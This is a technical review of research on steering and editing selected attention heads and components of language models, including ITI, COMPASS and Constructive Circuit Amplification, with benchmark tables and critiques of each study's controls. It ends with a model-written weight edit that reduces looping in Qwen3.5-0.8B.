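| Model and benchmark | Input length (tokens) | Without DySCO | With DySCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, city routes | 16,000 | 19 | 33 |
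| Qwen3-32B, city routes | 32,000 | 21 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B, MRCR | 128,000 | 16.1 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, LongBench v2 | 64,000 | 43.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, LongBench v2 | 128,000 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 128,000 | 46 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B, average of four recall tasks | 128,000 | 50.8 | 51.0 |

Ye and colleagues tuned β and the other settings on MRCR, so the MRCR gain is the least trustworthy. They used the same settings everywhere else. The LongBench v2 gain at 128,000 tokens, which they give as 6.7 points in one place and 6.1 in another, amounts to fewer than 20 questions, but it persisted when they changed the settings. Every variant they tried scored at least 31.7. DySCO slightly lowered LongBench v2 scores when the model's written reasoning was switched off.

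Retrieval heads and step-by-step updating seem essential for the routes, while simpler versions still give part of the gain on real documents. When random heads chose the tokens, the model scored 20 on the 16,000-token routes, barely above the unmodified model's 19. On the real documents of LongBench v2, at 64,000 tokens, it scored 47.0, which is nearly half of the full gain. Choosing the tokens once and keeping them throughout gave scores of 23 and 47.5 on the same two tests.

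The extra partial run adds about 60% to the computation for each generated token. Reading a long prompt takes far more computation than writing a short answer, so the total rises by only 4% to 6% when the model generates 8,000 tokens from a 128,000-token input. But generation on Qwen3-8B slowed from 6.1 to 3.6 tokens per second. The slowdown would be larger relative to a fast attention implementation, which Ye and colleagues estimate would reach 17.8 tokens per second without DySCO. Peak memory doesn't increase.

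A simpler method uses the same heads without changing the model's attention. Zhang, Yin and colleagues ranked passages by how much attention these heads gave them, then gave the model a new prompt containing only the top-ranked passages. This improved Llama-3.1-8B's performance by over 10% on two long-input benchmarks.

### Attention is a poor guide to effect

CodeSteer favours heads that already attend to the right text. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that these are the heads worth steering. The study covers words whose translation depends on context, such as English "it", which becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German depending on a noun that may be in an earlier sentence.

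They make one head put 0.99 of its attention from the ambiguous word on a chosen cue, such as that noun, and split the remaining 0.01 among the other tokens. They then check whether the model ranks the right translation above versions with one wrong word. EuroLLM 1.7B did so 83.1% of the time without the intervention, and changing a single head could raise that by about 3 percentage points.

Testing every head with every pair of words would take thousands of runs, so Maka and colleagues rank them first with a gradient. They define a loss from the probabilities of the right word and the likeliest wrong one:

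$$L = \max(0,\; P_{\text{wrong}} - P_{\text{right}})$$

The gradient with respect to an attention weight estimates how much *L* would fall if the head attended more to the cue. The method averages this estimate over the dataset and runs the real intervention only on the top 3% of heads, which saves more than 96% of the computation. Averaging matters because the gradient on a single example can change sign as attention increases. The choice of loss also matters, since a ranking based only on the right word's log-probability was almost useless in six of seven tests. *L* compares the right word with its rival and is zero when the model is already right, so ranking by *L* picks out heads that could correct mistakes.

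The full analysis covered 50 combinations of model, language and phenomenon, with four models translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Some heads helped in several settings, including two in layer 18 of EuroLLM 1.7B that improved accuracy across different languages, phenomena and pairs of words. Maka and colleagues infer that the output of such heads is useful for more than one task. No gain was statistically significant for formality or inflection, two of the four phenomena.

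Other heads attended strongly to the cue but had no measurable effect on accuracy. When the researchers varied the attention of two of these heads from 0.01 to 0.99, accuracy stayed within its margin of error, probably because other heads supply the same information. A head's average attention is therefore not enough to predict whether raising it further will help, and researchers who select heads by average attention should also test them by intervention.

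### Intervening only when needed

All these methods also act on prompts the model would have answered correctly. Reweighting only when attention to the marked text is low can limit the damage. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that does this, SpotLight, which compares the share of attention on the marked text, ψ, with a target. If ψ is below the target, SpotLight adds log(target/ψ) to the scores of the marked tokens. With a target of 0.3 and a ψ of 0.1, this triples the marked tokens' weights before renormalisation and raises their share to 0.25. Guardieiro and colleagues warn that a fixed target can still take too much attention from the rest of the prompt. Low attention is also an imperfect sign of a wrong answer, as the translation heads show.

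A better trigger would be a prediction that the answer is wrong. The code-completion classifier from *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* comes close to providing one. It relies on AP-MAE, which treats each head's attention weights as an image and sorts the images into recurring patterns. The classifier was correct 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing.

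However, the researchers did not use these predictions to decide when to switch heads off. Their best net gain, 271 tokens out of 2,000 (13.6%), therefore came without reweighting or selective triggering.

A short calculation suggests what selective triggering could add. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers that the intervention corrects and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. If the classifier flags a share *t* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones, and the intervention runs only on flagged answers, then

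$$\text{net gain} = (1-p)\,t\,c - p\,f\,b$$

In the earlier illustration (*p* = 0.8, *c* = 0.371 and *b* = 0.1), intervening on every answer lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. If the model intervenes only on answers flagged by a classifier that is right 70% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers (*t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3), accuracy rises by 2.8 points. If the classifier is right 55% of the time, the gain is only 0.5 points. These figures assume that the intervention works equally well on flagged and unflagged answers, which an experiment would have to check. Each flagged answer also needs a second run of the model.

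## Adding a direction at selected heads

Scaling and reweighting both depend on what a head computes on a given prompt. A researcher can instead add the same vector to a head's output on every prompt. Inference-Time Intervention (2023) did this at a few dozen heads to make a model's answers more truthful. COMPASS (2026) did it at eight heads to improve a model's mathematics, and raised GSM8K accuracy by 14 to 39 percentage points. Most of that gain seems to come from steered models writing out intermediate steps that the prompt had told them to skip.

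### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads. Each probe predicted whether an answer was true from its head's 128 channels at the end of the question and answer. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.

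The researchers kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. At every token the model generates, they shift each of those heads' channels, $z_h$, towards the true side:

$$z_h \rightarrow z_h + c\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is a vector of length 1, *c* is a strength shared by all the heads, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along $\theta_h$. Activations vary much more in some heads than in others, so including $\sigma_h$ keeps each shift in proportion to the head's usual variation.

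Setting $\theta_h$ to the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones worked better than using the direction the probe learned. The first score in this table is the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always saying "I have no comment". Each row uses the strength that worked best for it.

| Change to LLaMA-7B | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
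|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Random direction, selected heads | 31.2% | 25.8% |
| Probe's direction, selected heads | 34.8% | 27.0% |
| Difference of averages, selected heads | 42.3% | 28.8% |
| All heads | 35.4% | 28.3% |

The gain was much smaller when the model only had to rank given answers. When both methods could learn from 5% of the questions, putting solved examples in the prompt raised the first score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the shifts and 51.4% for the two together. Stronger shifts made the model decline to comment more often. But the same vectors also helped on other questions, raising LLaMA's MMLU score from 35.7% to 40.2%.

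Because the shift is the same for every prompt, the shifts in one layer add up to a single constant vector. Li and colleagues point out that one can store this vector in the model as a bias, so steering needs almost no extra computation.

### A direction from right and wrong attempts

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, kept this form of shift but replaced true and false statements with the model's own attempts at mathematics. They ran the model once on each training problem with a direct-answer prompt and graded the result. They also saved every head's channels at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If $\mu_h^+$ is a head's average over problems the model got right and $\mu_h^-$ its average over those it got wrong, then

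$$\theta_h = \frac{\mu_h^+ - \mu_h^-}{\lVert \mu_h^+ - \mu_h^- \rVert}$$

For GSM8K and MATH, they balanced the groups at 800 right and 800 wrong attempts. The output matrix $W_O^h$ then converts the shift to the width of the residual stream, so steering replaces the head's output $a_h$ with

$$a_h + c\,v_h, \qquad v_h = \sigma_h\,\theta_h W_O^h$$

Adding the direction moves a head's activation far outside its usual range, not just from where the wrong attempts lie to where the right ones do. In the search they show, Dutta and colleagues report strengths of 15.66 standard deviations for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.53 for Qwen3-4B. If the groups of right and wrong attempts are equal in size, their averages can be at most two standard deviations apart. They reach that limit only when all the right attempts sit at one point and all the wrong ones at another, because any spread within the groups increases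 the standard deviation. A strength of 15.66 therefore moves the activation at least 7.8 times the distance between the averages.

### Encoding correctness without affecting the answer

A difference of averages can be computed for every head, even one that doesn't influence the answer. Right attempts tend to come from easier problems, which may be shorter or contain fewer numbers. A probe on a head that tracks length could therefore predict success fairly well, but pushing that head's output towards "short problem" wouldn't help the model add. Another head might carry information about whether the model will succeed, but write it in a direction that no later component uses and that barely changes any token's logit. A probe can't distinguish these heads from useful ones because it uses only the head's activation and doesn't measure how that activation affects the answer.

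*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a probe can read and what has a causal effect. It cites work in which steering failed once a model had committed to a line of reasoning, even though the model's activations still encoded uncertainty. The distinction also matters outside mathematics. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) steered three families of models to refuse requests, flatter users less or write in verse. Steering heads selected for their causal effect on the response worked better than steering random heads or heads chosen by probes.

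### Choosing heads by the first token

COMPASS ranks heads by how much they would change the first token of the answer. Let $p_y^+$ be the share of right answers that open with token *y*, and $p_y^-$ the share of wrong ones. Combining these differences with the vectors $u_y$ that the model uses to compute each token's logit gives a target direction, and a head's score is how far its vector pushes along it:

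$$u = \sum_y (p_y^+ - p_y^-)\,u_y, \qquad \text{score}(h) = v_h \cdot u$$

In the example Dutta and colleagues plot, right answers tend to open with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. To use invented numbers, suppose that "To" opens 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while the dollar sign opens 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The differences are +0.4 and −0.4. If one head's vector adds 0.5 to the logit of "To" and 0.1 to that of the dollar sign, its score is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. A head that adds 0.8 to both logits has a score of zero. LOCOS uses only the right token, so it would rate the second head higher.

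Dutta and colleagues compute the score before steering the head, so it is a prediction. It ignores later layers and the final normalisation, so they trust it to rank heads within a layer but not across distant layers. To choose layers, they sum the positive scores in each. The total stays near zero for about the first two thirds of the network and rises sharply over the last four to six layers.

They then try groups of layers that begin somewhere in this rise and run to the end of the network, steering the eight best heads in each group. They compare the groups on 300 problems set aside for this. A given *c* adds a larger vector to some heads than to others, so they adjust *c* to make the total size of the added vectors equal across groups. They then evaluate the best combination of layers and strength on the test set.

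In the reported search, the last layer alone worked best on Llama and the last two layers worked best on Qwen. This is weak evidence that earlier heads matter less, because a score that counts only direct effects on the logits will favour late layers.

### Results on three benchmarks

Dutta and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-12B on GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP, a set of one-step arithmetic problems. They compared COMPASS with Inference-Time Intervention and with Fractional Reasoning, which steers every layer along the difference between chain-of-thought and direct-answer prompts.

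| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | Inference-Time Intervention | Fractional Reasoning | COMPASS | Average tokens, direct and COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 93, 143 |
| Llama, SVAMP | 81.0% | 68.7% | 81.0% | 85.7% | 48, 81 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 45.2% | 345, 515 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 68, 138 |
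| Qwen, SVAMP | 81.0% | 44.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 22, 68 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 250, 404 |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 65.4% | 88.0% | 67, 140 |
| Gemma, SVAMP | 74.7% | 64.0% | 85.6% | 79.3% | 3, 51 |
| Gemma, MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 72.7% | 79.8% | 347, 366 |

COMPASS beat the direct answer in all nine cases. Its three gains on GSM8K were 16.9, 13.6 and 38.6 points, an average of 23. The abstract gives 16 points, close to the average for Llama and Qwen alone.

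Steering the heads that best predict correctness lowered accuracy in eight of the nine cases. Those heads do affect the answer, since shifting them lowered Qwen's accuracy on SVAMP by 37 points, but their probe accuracy didn't show whether the effect would help. The comparison puts Inference-Time Intervention at a disadvantage, though. The strengths that Dutta and colleagues tried for it started at 8, and a strength near zero would at least have matched the direct answer's accuracy. They also steered 8 heads, while Li and colleagues had steered 48.

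### Controls

The main control experiment used Llama on MATH-500, with the same strength and layers in every steered run. Accuracy was 40.8% without steering. Steering the eight selected heads along the correctness direction raised it to 45.0%. Steering eight random heads instead gave 41.1%, and steering the selected heads along a random direction lowered accuracy to 39.7%.

This suggests that both the heads and the direction matter, but Dutta and colleagues ran the control on the case with the smallest gain in the table. Selected and random heads differ by about 20 questions out of 500, and some of that difference could be chance. The starting accuracy is also lower than the 42.4% in the main table, and the gain over 42.4% is only 2.6 points. Repeating the control with Qwen on the same benchmark, where COMPASS gained over 20 points, would be more informative.

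The vectors added at the random heads were probably also smaller. A head scores well partly because its vector is large, and Dutta and colleagues held *c* fixed here, whereas they had matched the total size of the added vectors when comparing layers. Some of the selected heads' advantage may therefore come from the larger size of their added vectors.

On Llama's GSM8K problems, steering fewer heads still helped:

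| Heads steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% |
| 1 | 75.1% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 4 | 81.9% |
| 8 | 83.7% |

One head produced more than half of the full gain, with a smaller total push because *c* again stayed fixed. Dutta and colleagues conclude that a few heads account for most of the effect. But when all the steered heads are in one layer, as in the Llama search, their vectors add up to one constant vector, just as in Inference-Time Intervention. Adding that vector directly to the residual stream would make the model behave identically. The heads are a good place to find a useful vector, but that doesn't mean the model's reasoning happens in them. Adding the target direction *u* itself, scaled to the same size, would test whether the heads are needed.

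Reversing the direction lowered accuracy well below the unsteered level. Llama's GSM8K accuracy was 65.0% unsteered, 82.9% with the normal direction, and 46.8% with the reversed one. Qwen's MATH-500 accuracy fell from 53.8% unsteered to 28.0% with the reversed direction. So the sign of the vector matters, and not every large disturbance raises accuracy.

### Transfer to GSM-Plus and HARP

Dutta and colleagues also applied the vectors to two new benchmarks without refitting anything. One of them, GSM-Plus, consists of altered GSM8K test problems. The researchers removed the problems with no answer, which left 9,233. With the heads, direction and strength from GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 71.1% and Qwen's from 65.6% to 80.4%.

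HARP has 4,780 problems from American mathematics competitions and is harder than MATH-500. With the settings from MATH, Qwen's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 49.1%. Llama's rose only from 21.5% to 22.7%, though its average answer grew from 366 tokens to 750. A chain-of-thought prompt brought Llama to 27.1%.

Given these results, the gains are unlikely to come from overfitting to particular questions. The results are weaker evidence that the vector improves reasoning in general, because a vector that makes a model write out its steps would also transfer to any benchmark where doing so helps.

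### Gains from written working

In one GSM8K problem, Mary gets 1 kg of milk from each of 15 sheep and 2 kg from each of another 15. Llama's direct answer is 15 kg. The steered model begins with "To find the total milk collected", calculates 15 kg and 30 kg for the two groups, and adds them to get 45 kg. Steered answers were longer on average in all nine cases in the table, and more than twice as long in four of them. Gemma's result on MATH-500 was the only large gain without much extra text, with accuracy rising 11.4 points and length about 5%.

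The models had so much room to improve because the prompts asked for direct answers. Llama's ends with "Give me the answer directly", and Qwen's adds "Do not show any working or explanation". The steered models do better partly because they write more despite these instructions. He and colleagues found a similar effect with a sparse-autoencoder feature, which also raised direct-answer scores by getting models to write more.

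COMPASS, by contrast, needs only right and wrong outcomes, as Dutta and colleagues emphasise. It doesn't involve choosing a feature for reasoning or comparing two kinds of prompt. But those outcomes probably also reflect whether the model wrote out its working. In the COMPASS baseline, Llama's direct answers on GSM8K averaged 93 tokens and were right 66.8% of the time. With the prompt that He and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 17 tokens and were right 24.5% of the time. So Llama was probably already showing its working on many problems in the COMPASS baseline, and doing better on those. If so, sorting the attempts by correctness also sorts them by whether the model wrote out a solution, and "To" is a natural way to begin a solution.

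The result for the reversed direction fits this account. Reversing the direction would make "To" less likely, so the model would show its working less often than the unsteered model does, and its accuracy would fall below the baseline. Shorter answers under the reversed direction would help to confirm this.

A chain-of-thought prompt does about as well as COMPASS on Llama, scoring 83.4% on GSM8K, 85.0% on SVAMP and 47.0% on MATH-500. On the other two models, it does better in the cases that can be compared here:

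| Model and benchmark | COMPASS | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 88.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemma, SVAMP | 79.3% | 94.3% |

The practical advantage of COMPASS is that it used 20% to 70% fewer tokens than these prompts. But the prompts call for thorough solutions, and Llama's specifies a heading for each step of a longer problem. A prompt for two or three lines of working would be a fairer comparison, and might save many of the same tokens without access to the model's activations.

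### Would forcing the first word do as much?

On Llama, the method adds the vectors in the last layer, so only that layer's MLP, the final normalisation and the logits come after them. The altered stream doesn't feed into any other token position. The steering can therefore affect the rest of a solution only by changing which tokens the model generates, and the method selects heads for their effect on the first token. Dutta and colleagues don't report the natural test, which is to force the unmodified model to begin with "To" and let it continue.

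The closest evidence comes from *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), which trained a single vector at one layer using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The rest of the model stayed frozen. With sampled answers, a vector trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%. Its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first token. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unmodified model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain by the researchers' estimate.

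On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector favoured "Step" instead. Adding that word to the prompt worked better than using the vector under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector continues to act at every later token, where its effect may be unwanted.

These vectors are added after the last MLP, while COMPASS adds its vectors just before it. Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector at that earlier position on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it reached 38.8%, compared with 29.4% for the later position. Their vector from the layer before, which works in much the same way, also favoured words that continue a calculation, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". So forcing "To" would probably reproduce much of the COMPASS gain on Llama, but perhaps not all of it. The share could be larger than in Sinii and colleagues' experiments if the first word mostly determines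 whether Llama shows its working at all.

### When the model already shows its working

Steering seems to add much less when the baseline includes written reasoning. Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made separate vectors for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the most plausible explanation). Each vector comes from a probe that separates the activations of successful and failed answers. They added the vector to the whole residual stream at layer 13, at every generated token, without selecting heads.

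On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 76.3% without steering, which suggests that it was already writing out its solutions. The three vectors raised this to between 77.8% and 78.3%. Refined versions, which training had moved slightly closer together, reached at most 79.4%.

The original three vectors are nearly perpendicular, yet their GSM8K gains are within 0.6 points of each other. If each vector strengthened a different kind of reasoning, grade-school arithmetic would be unlikely to benefit almost equally from all three. A shared effect, such as making the model write out slightly more of its working, would explain the pattern at least as well. This is plausible because the prompts Wang and Lei used to build the vectors ask for reasoning more explicitly for successful answers than for failed ones. The GSM8K comparison also doesn't include a random vector of the same size, so it can't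 show whether the gains come from these particular directions or from any disturbance of that size.

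## Writing the change into the weights

Researchers can fold a scaling factor or a steering vector into a model's weights without training. Training the selected components, or rewriting their weights with a formula, allows changes that a single scaling factor can't make. Prakash and colleagues trained selected components on the exact words where a model's solutions to arithmetic problems went wrong, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points. It rose about as much when they trained the whole model, so most of the gain seems to come from finding the right words to train on.

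In November 2026, other researchers reported gains from weight edits written by language models. One edit raised a small model's score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly by stopping the model from repeating itself until it ran out of tokens.

### Finding the token that decides the answer

Constructive Circuit Amplification, a method from Prakash and colleagues, needs pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. The researchers take the model's greedy solution, check whether it is correct, and then sample a solution with the opposite result. Sampling doesn't always produce one, so they got 512 pairs from 676 training problems for Gemma-2-9b-Instruct.

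The next step is to find where the two solutions diverge. In the problem about absent pupils, they first differ after "38 are girls", where one has a comma and the other a full stop. The model still reaches the right answer if it continues greedily from the full stop, so training on this difference would mostly teach it about punctuation.

Prakash and colleagues call this simple comparison the prefix method. Their alternative, the branching method, tests each token by its consequences. They give the model the first token of the sampled solution, let it finish greedily and check the answer. They then give it the first two tokens, then the first three, until the final answer changes. If *f* is the answer the model reaches greedily from a given beginning, the pivotal token $y_k$ of a wrong solution satisfies

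$$f(y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}) = \text{right}, \qquad f(y_1,\dots,y_k) = \text{wrong}$$

In the example, the pivotal token is "no". The training pair consists of the text up to "6 girls were absent, but", the desired token "the" and the undesired token "no". When the greedy solution is wrong and the sampled one is right, the search looks for the token that turns the answer from wrong to right. This search takes a lot of computation because each token tested requires a complete solution, so if the answer changes at the 60th token, one training pair takes 60 completions.

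The model already prefers "the" to "no" after "but", so training on this pair strengthens that preference rather than correcting an error in the greedy output. If "no" had been the top token, adding it would have left the greedy solution unchanged, and the answer couldn't have flipped. Only the pairs in which the greedy solution was wrong train the model to reverse its preference.

### Selecting components by doubling them

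The second step finds components that favour the desired token when amplified. Each neuron gets a mask entry $m_i$ between 0 and 1. So do three parts of the attention heads: the queries and keys, whose match determines where a head attends, and the values, which hold what it copies. The mask changes a component's output $h_i$ as follows:

$$h_i \;\rightarrow\; m_i \cdot 2h_i + (1-m_i)\,h_i = (1+m_i)\,h_i$$

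An entry of 0 leaves the output alone and an entry of 1 doubles it, so the amplification factor is $s = 1 + m_i$. With the model's weights frozen, the researchers train all the entries together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\text{logit}_{\text{desired}} - \text{logit}_{\text{undesired}}\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first part falls as the desired token's lead grows. The second adds a penalty for every component amplified, so an entry grows only if raising it increases the lead faster than λ. When all the entries are 0, the rate at which the lead grows with $m_i$ is the gradient estimate of amplification from the section on finding components. The search then updates this rate as other components change. Prakash and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01.

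Doubling a head's values doubles what the head writes, like the output scaling of Su and colleagues. In a standard transformer, doubling the queries or the keys instead doubles the attention scores, which concentrates attention on the tokens that already score highest. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get 73% and 27% of the attention, but with doubled scores they get 88% and 12%. Between 80% and 89% of the selected head parts were queries or keys, so for heads the search mostly found places where sharper attention would help.

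The paper describes the masks as sparse, since each covers less than 2% of the components. That percentage mostly reflects the neurons, which vastly outnumber the heads. This table compares the average numbers selected with the totals implied by each model's published dimensions:

| Model | Share of all components | Query heads selected | Neurons selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 337 of 672 | 649 of 602,112 |
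| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 180 of 208 | 3,969 of 239,616 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 767 of 1,600 | 1,567 of 552,960 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 376 of 1,024 | 494 of 352,256 |

The mask for the smallest model includes the queries of 87% of its heads. A head's query matrix has far more weights than a neuron, so the masks cover roughly 3% to 8% of the models' weights. That is a small share, but it is hard to call it a handful of components. The abstract's phrase "as little as 1.59%" refers to the largest of the four masks, the one associated with the 11.4-point gain.

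### Training the selected components

In the third step, the researchers remove the doubling and train the selected components by gradient descent. The loss is the same logit difference without the penalty. They take 50 steps, each computed from all the training pairs, measure accuracy on 400 validation questions along the way, and keep the most accurate version. This check matters because pushing the two logits further apart always lowers the loss, even when the right token's logit is already well above the other.

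Training can change any weight in a selected component, so it doesn't necessarily increase the component's output. "Amplification" therefore describes how Prakash and colleagues chose the components better than it describes how training changed them. They also don't report the accuracy of a model with the doubling left in place, which would have tested literal amplification.

They evaluated the method on 2,000 test questions from GSM-Symbolic. To separate the benefit of the mask from that of the token search, they repeated the training without a mask, so that any component could change. The table shows the original accuracy, followed by the gains in percentage points. Every column except LoRA is averaged over three random seeds.

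| Model | Original accuracy | Prefix, masked | Prefix, unmasked | Branching, masked | Branching, unmasked | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 4.1 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 2.9 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

Finding the right token helped. Averaged over the four models, the branching method raised the gain from 3.2 to 7.2 points with the mask and from 4.8 to 7.5 points without it. The two methods produced training sets of almost the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

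The mask did little to improve accuracy. With branching data, it raised accuracy on two models and lowered it on the other two, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, which is about as much as accuracy varies between seeds. With prefix data, it lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 6.2 points. One possible reason is that the mask is derived from the same pairs used for training. If a pair concerns a comma, the search will target components that affect the comma.

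Without the mask, the method is ordinary fine-tuning on a short list of decisive tokens, which was enough to produce the gain on these four models. The comparison doesn't show that the selected components are no better than others. Showing that would require testing a mask of the same size with randomly chosen components.

### The comparison with LoRA

LoRA, the standard light fine-tuning method, did better than the masked version on two models and worse on the other two. Each LoRA figure is the best test score among eight learning rates, which favours LoRA. Even so, LoRA worked poorly on some models. Gemma-2-9B reached 85.0% at one learning rate, but fell to 66.8% at the next higher rate and to 60.1% at the highest. OLMo-2-7B never gained more than 0.7 points, and its worst score was 44.2%.

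The methods also used different training data. LoRA learned from the full training questions, while Prakash and colleagues trained the components on single tokens from the model's own solutions. They did not train LoRA on the paired data because they consider it part of their method and because it is a much smaller training set. That is reasonable for comparing two complete methods, but it does not show whether LoRA would have done as well with the same pairs and the same loss. The unmasked results suggest that it might have done as well.

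### Scores on other tests

If the mask doesn't raise accuracy, it could still be useful for protecting other abilities. Prakash and colleagues measured the updated models on MMLU, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, a set of factual trivia questions. MMLU scores barely moved: the changes from their method ranged from −0.6 to +0.8 points across humanities and science subjects. The other two tests varied more:

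| Model and training data | TriviaQA, masked | TriviaQA, unmasked | TruthfulQA, masked | TruthfulQA, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, prefix | −0.4 | −4.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, branching | +2.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, prefix | +0.8 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, branching | +1.3 | +1.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B, prefix | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B, branching | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
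| OLMo-2-7B, prefix | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, branching | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +2.0 |

The mask helped most clearly on Gemma-2-9B with prefix data, where the TriviaQA score fell by 4.0 points after unmasked training but only 0.4 after masked training. With branching data, which anyone using the method would choose, no score fell by more than 0.6 points with or without the mask. LoRA's largest losses were 1.0 point on MMLU's humanities subjects and 2.0 points on TruthfulQA, both on Gemma-2-2B.

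### The same templates in training and testing

Prakash and colleagues split the 50 variants of each GSM-Symbolic template into 26 for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing. The test questions are new, but many are versions of problems the model trained on, so the scores can't show whether the gain extends to other kinds of problem.

The researchers trained only on templates where the model was right less than 80% of the time. For Gemma-2-9B, that left 26 of the 100 templates. If its 7.4-point gain came entirely from those templates, accuracy on them rose by about 28 points on average. Separate scores for the other 74 templates would be a useful first check, though the model had less room to improve on them.

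### Other methods that train or edit selected heads

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) had already selected heads first and trained afterwards. It identifies the heads that matter most for learning a task, then trains a vector to add to each one's output while the rest of the model stays frozen. It resembles Inference-Time Intervention, except that it finds the vectors by training. Ma and Okazaki (2026) instead use heads to produce the training signal. They contrast a model's normal outputs with its outputs when its retrieval heads are switched off, and train the model towards the normal ones.

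*ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) looks for the heads behind overly short reasoning and edits their weights so that the model reasons for longer, which improved accuracy. Like COMPASS, it helps by changing how much the model writes. The edits that language models wrote in November 2026 instead make a model write less.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a much smaller model, Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra could analyse and change the smaller model's weights in Python and had a budget of 50 test runs, each on a batch of practice problems or texts. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that this is ordinary engineering work, unlike the experiments in *Sparks* in which Astra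 read the raw weights of tiny networks.

Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, a problem its documentation warns about. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra's prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no way to fix it.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair has a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra averaged the residual stream over the looping texts and over the productive ones, then took the difference between the two averages. This difference, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction *u*.

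Astra then changed the output matrices of two MLP layers, 15 and 19. Each column $w_j$ of such a matrix is the fixed vector that one neuron writes, and the edit replaces it with

$$w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

The product $u \cdot w_j$ is how much the neuron writes along the loop direction. At α = 1, the edit removes that part. Astra settled on α = 6, which reverses it. A neuron that wrote +1 along *u* now writes −5, so whenever the neuron is active, it pushes the stream away from looping. The rest of its vector stays the same. Astra edited the 64 neurons in each edited layer that wrote most along *u* on looping text. Each neuron's vector has 1,024 entries, so the edit changes 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

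Astra tested several versions on fresh practice problems along the way:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

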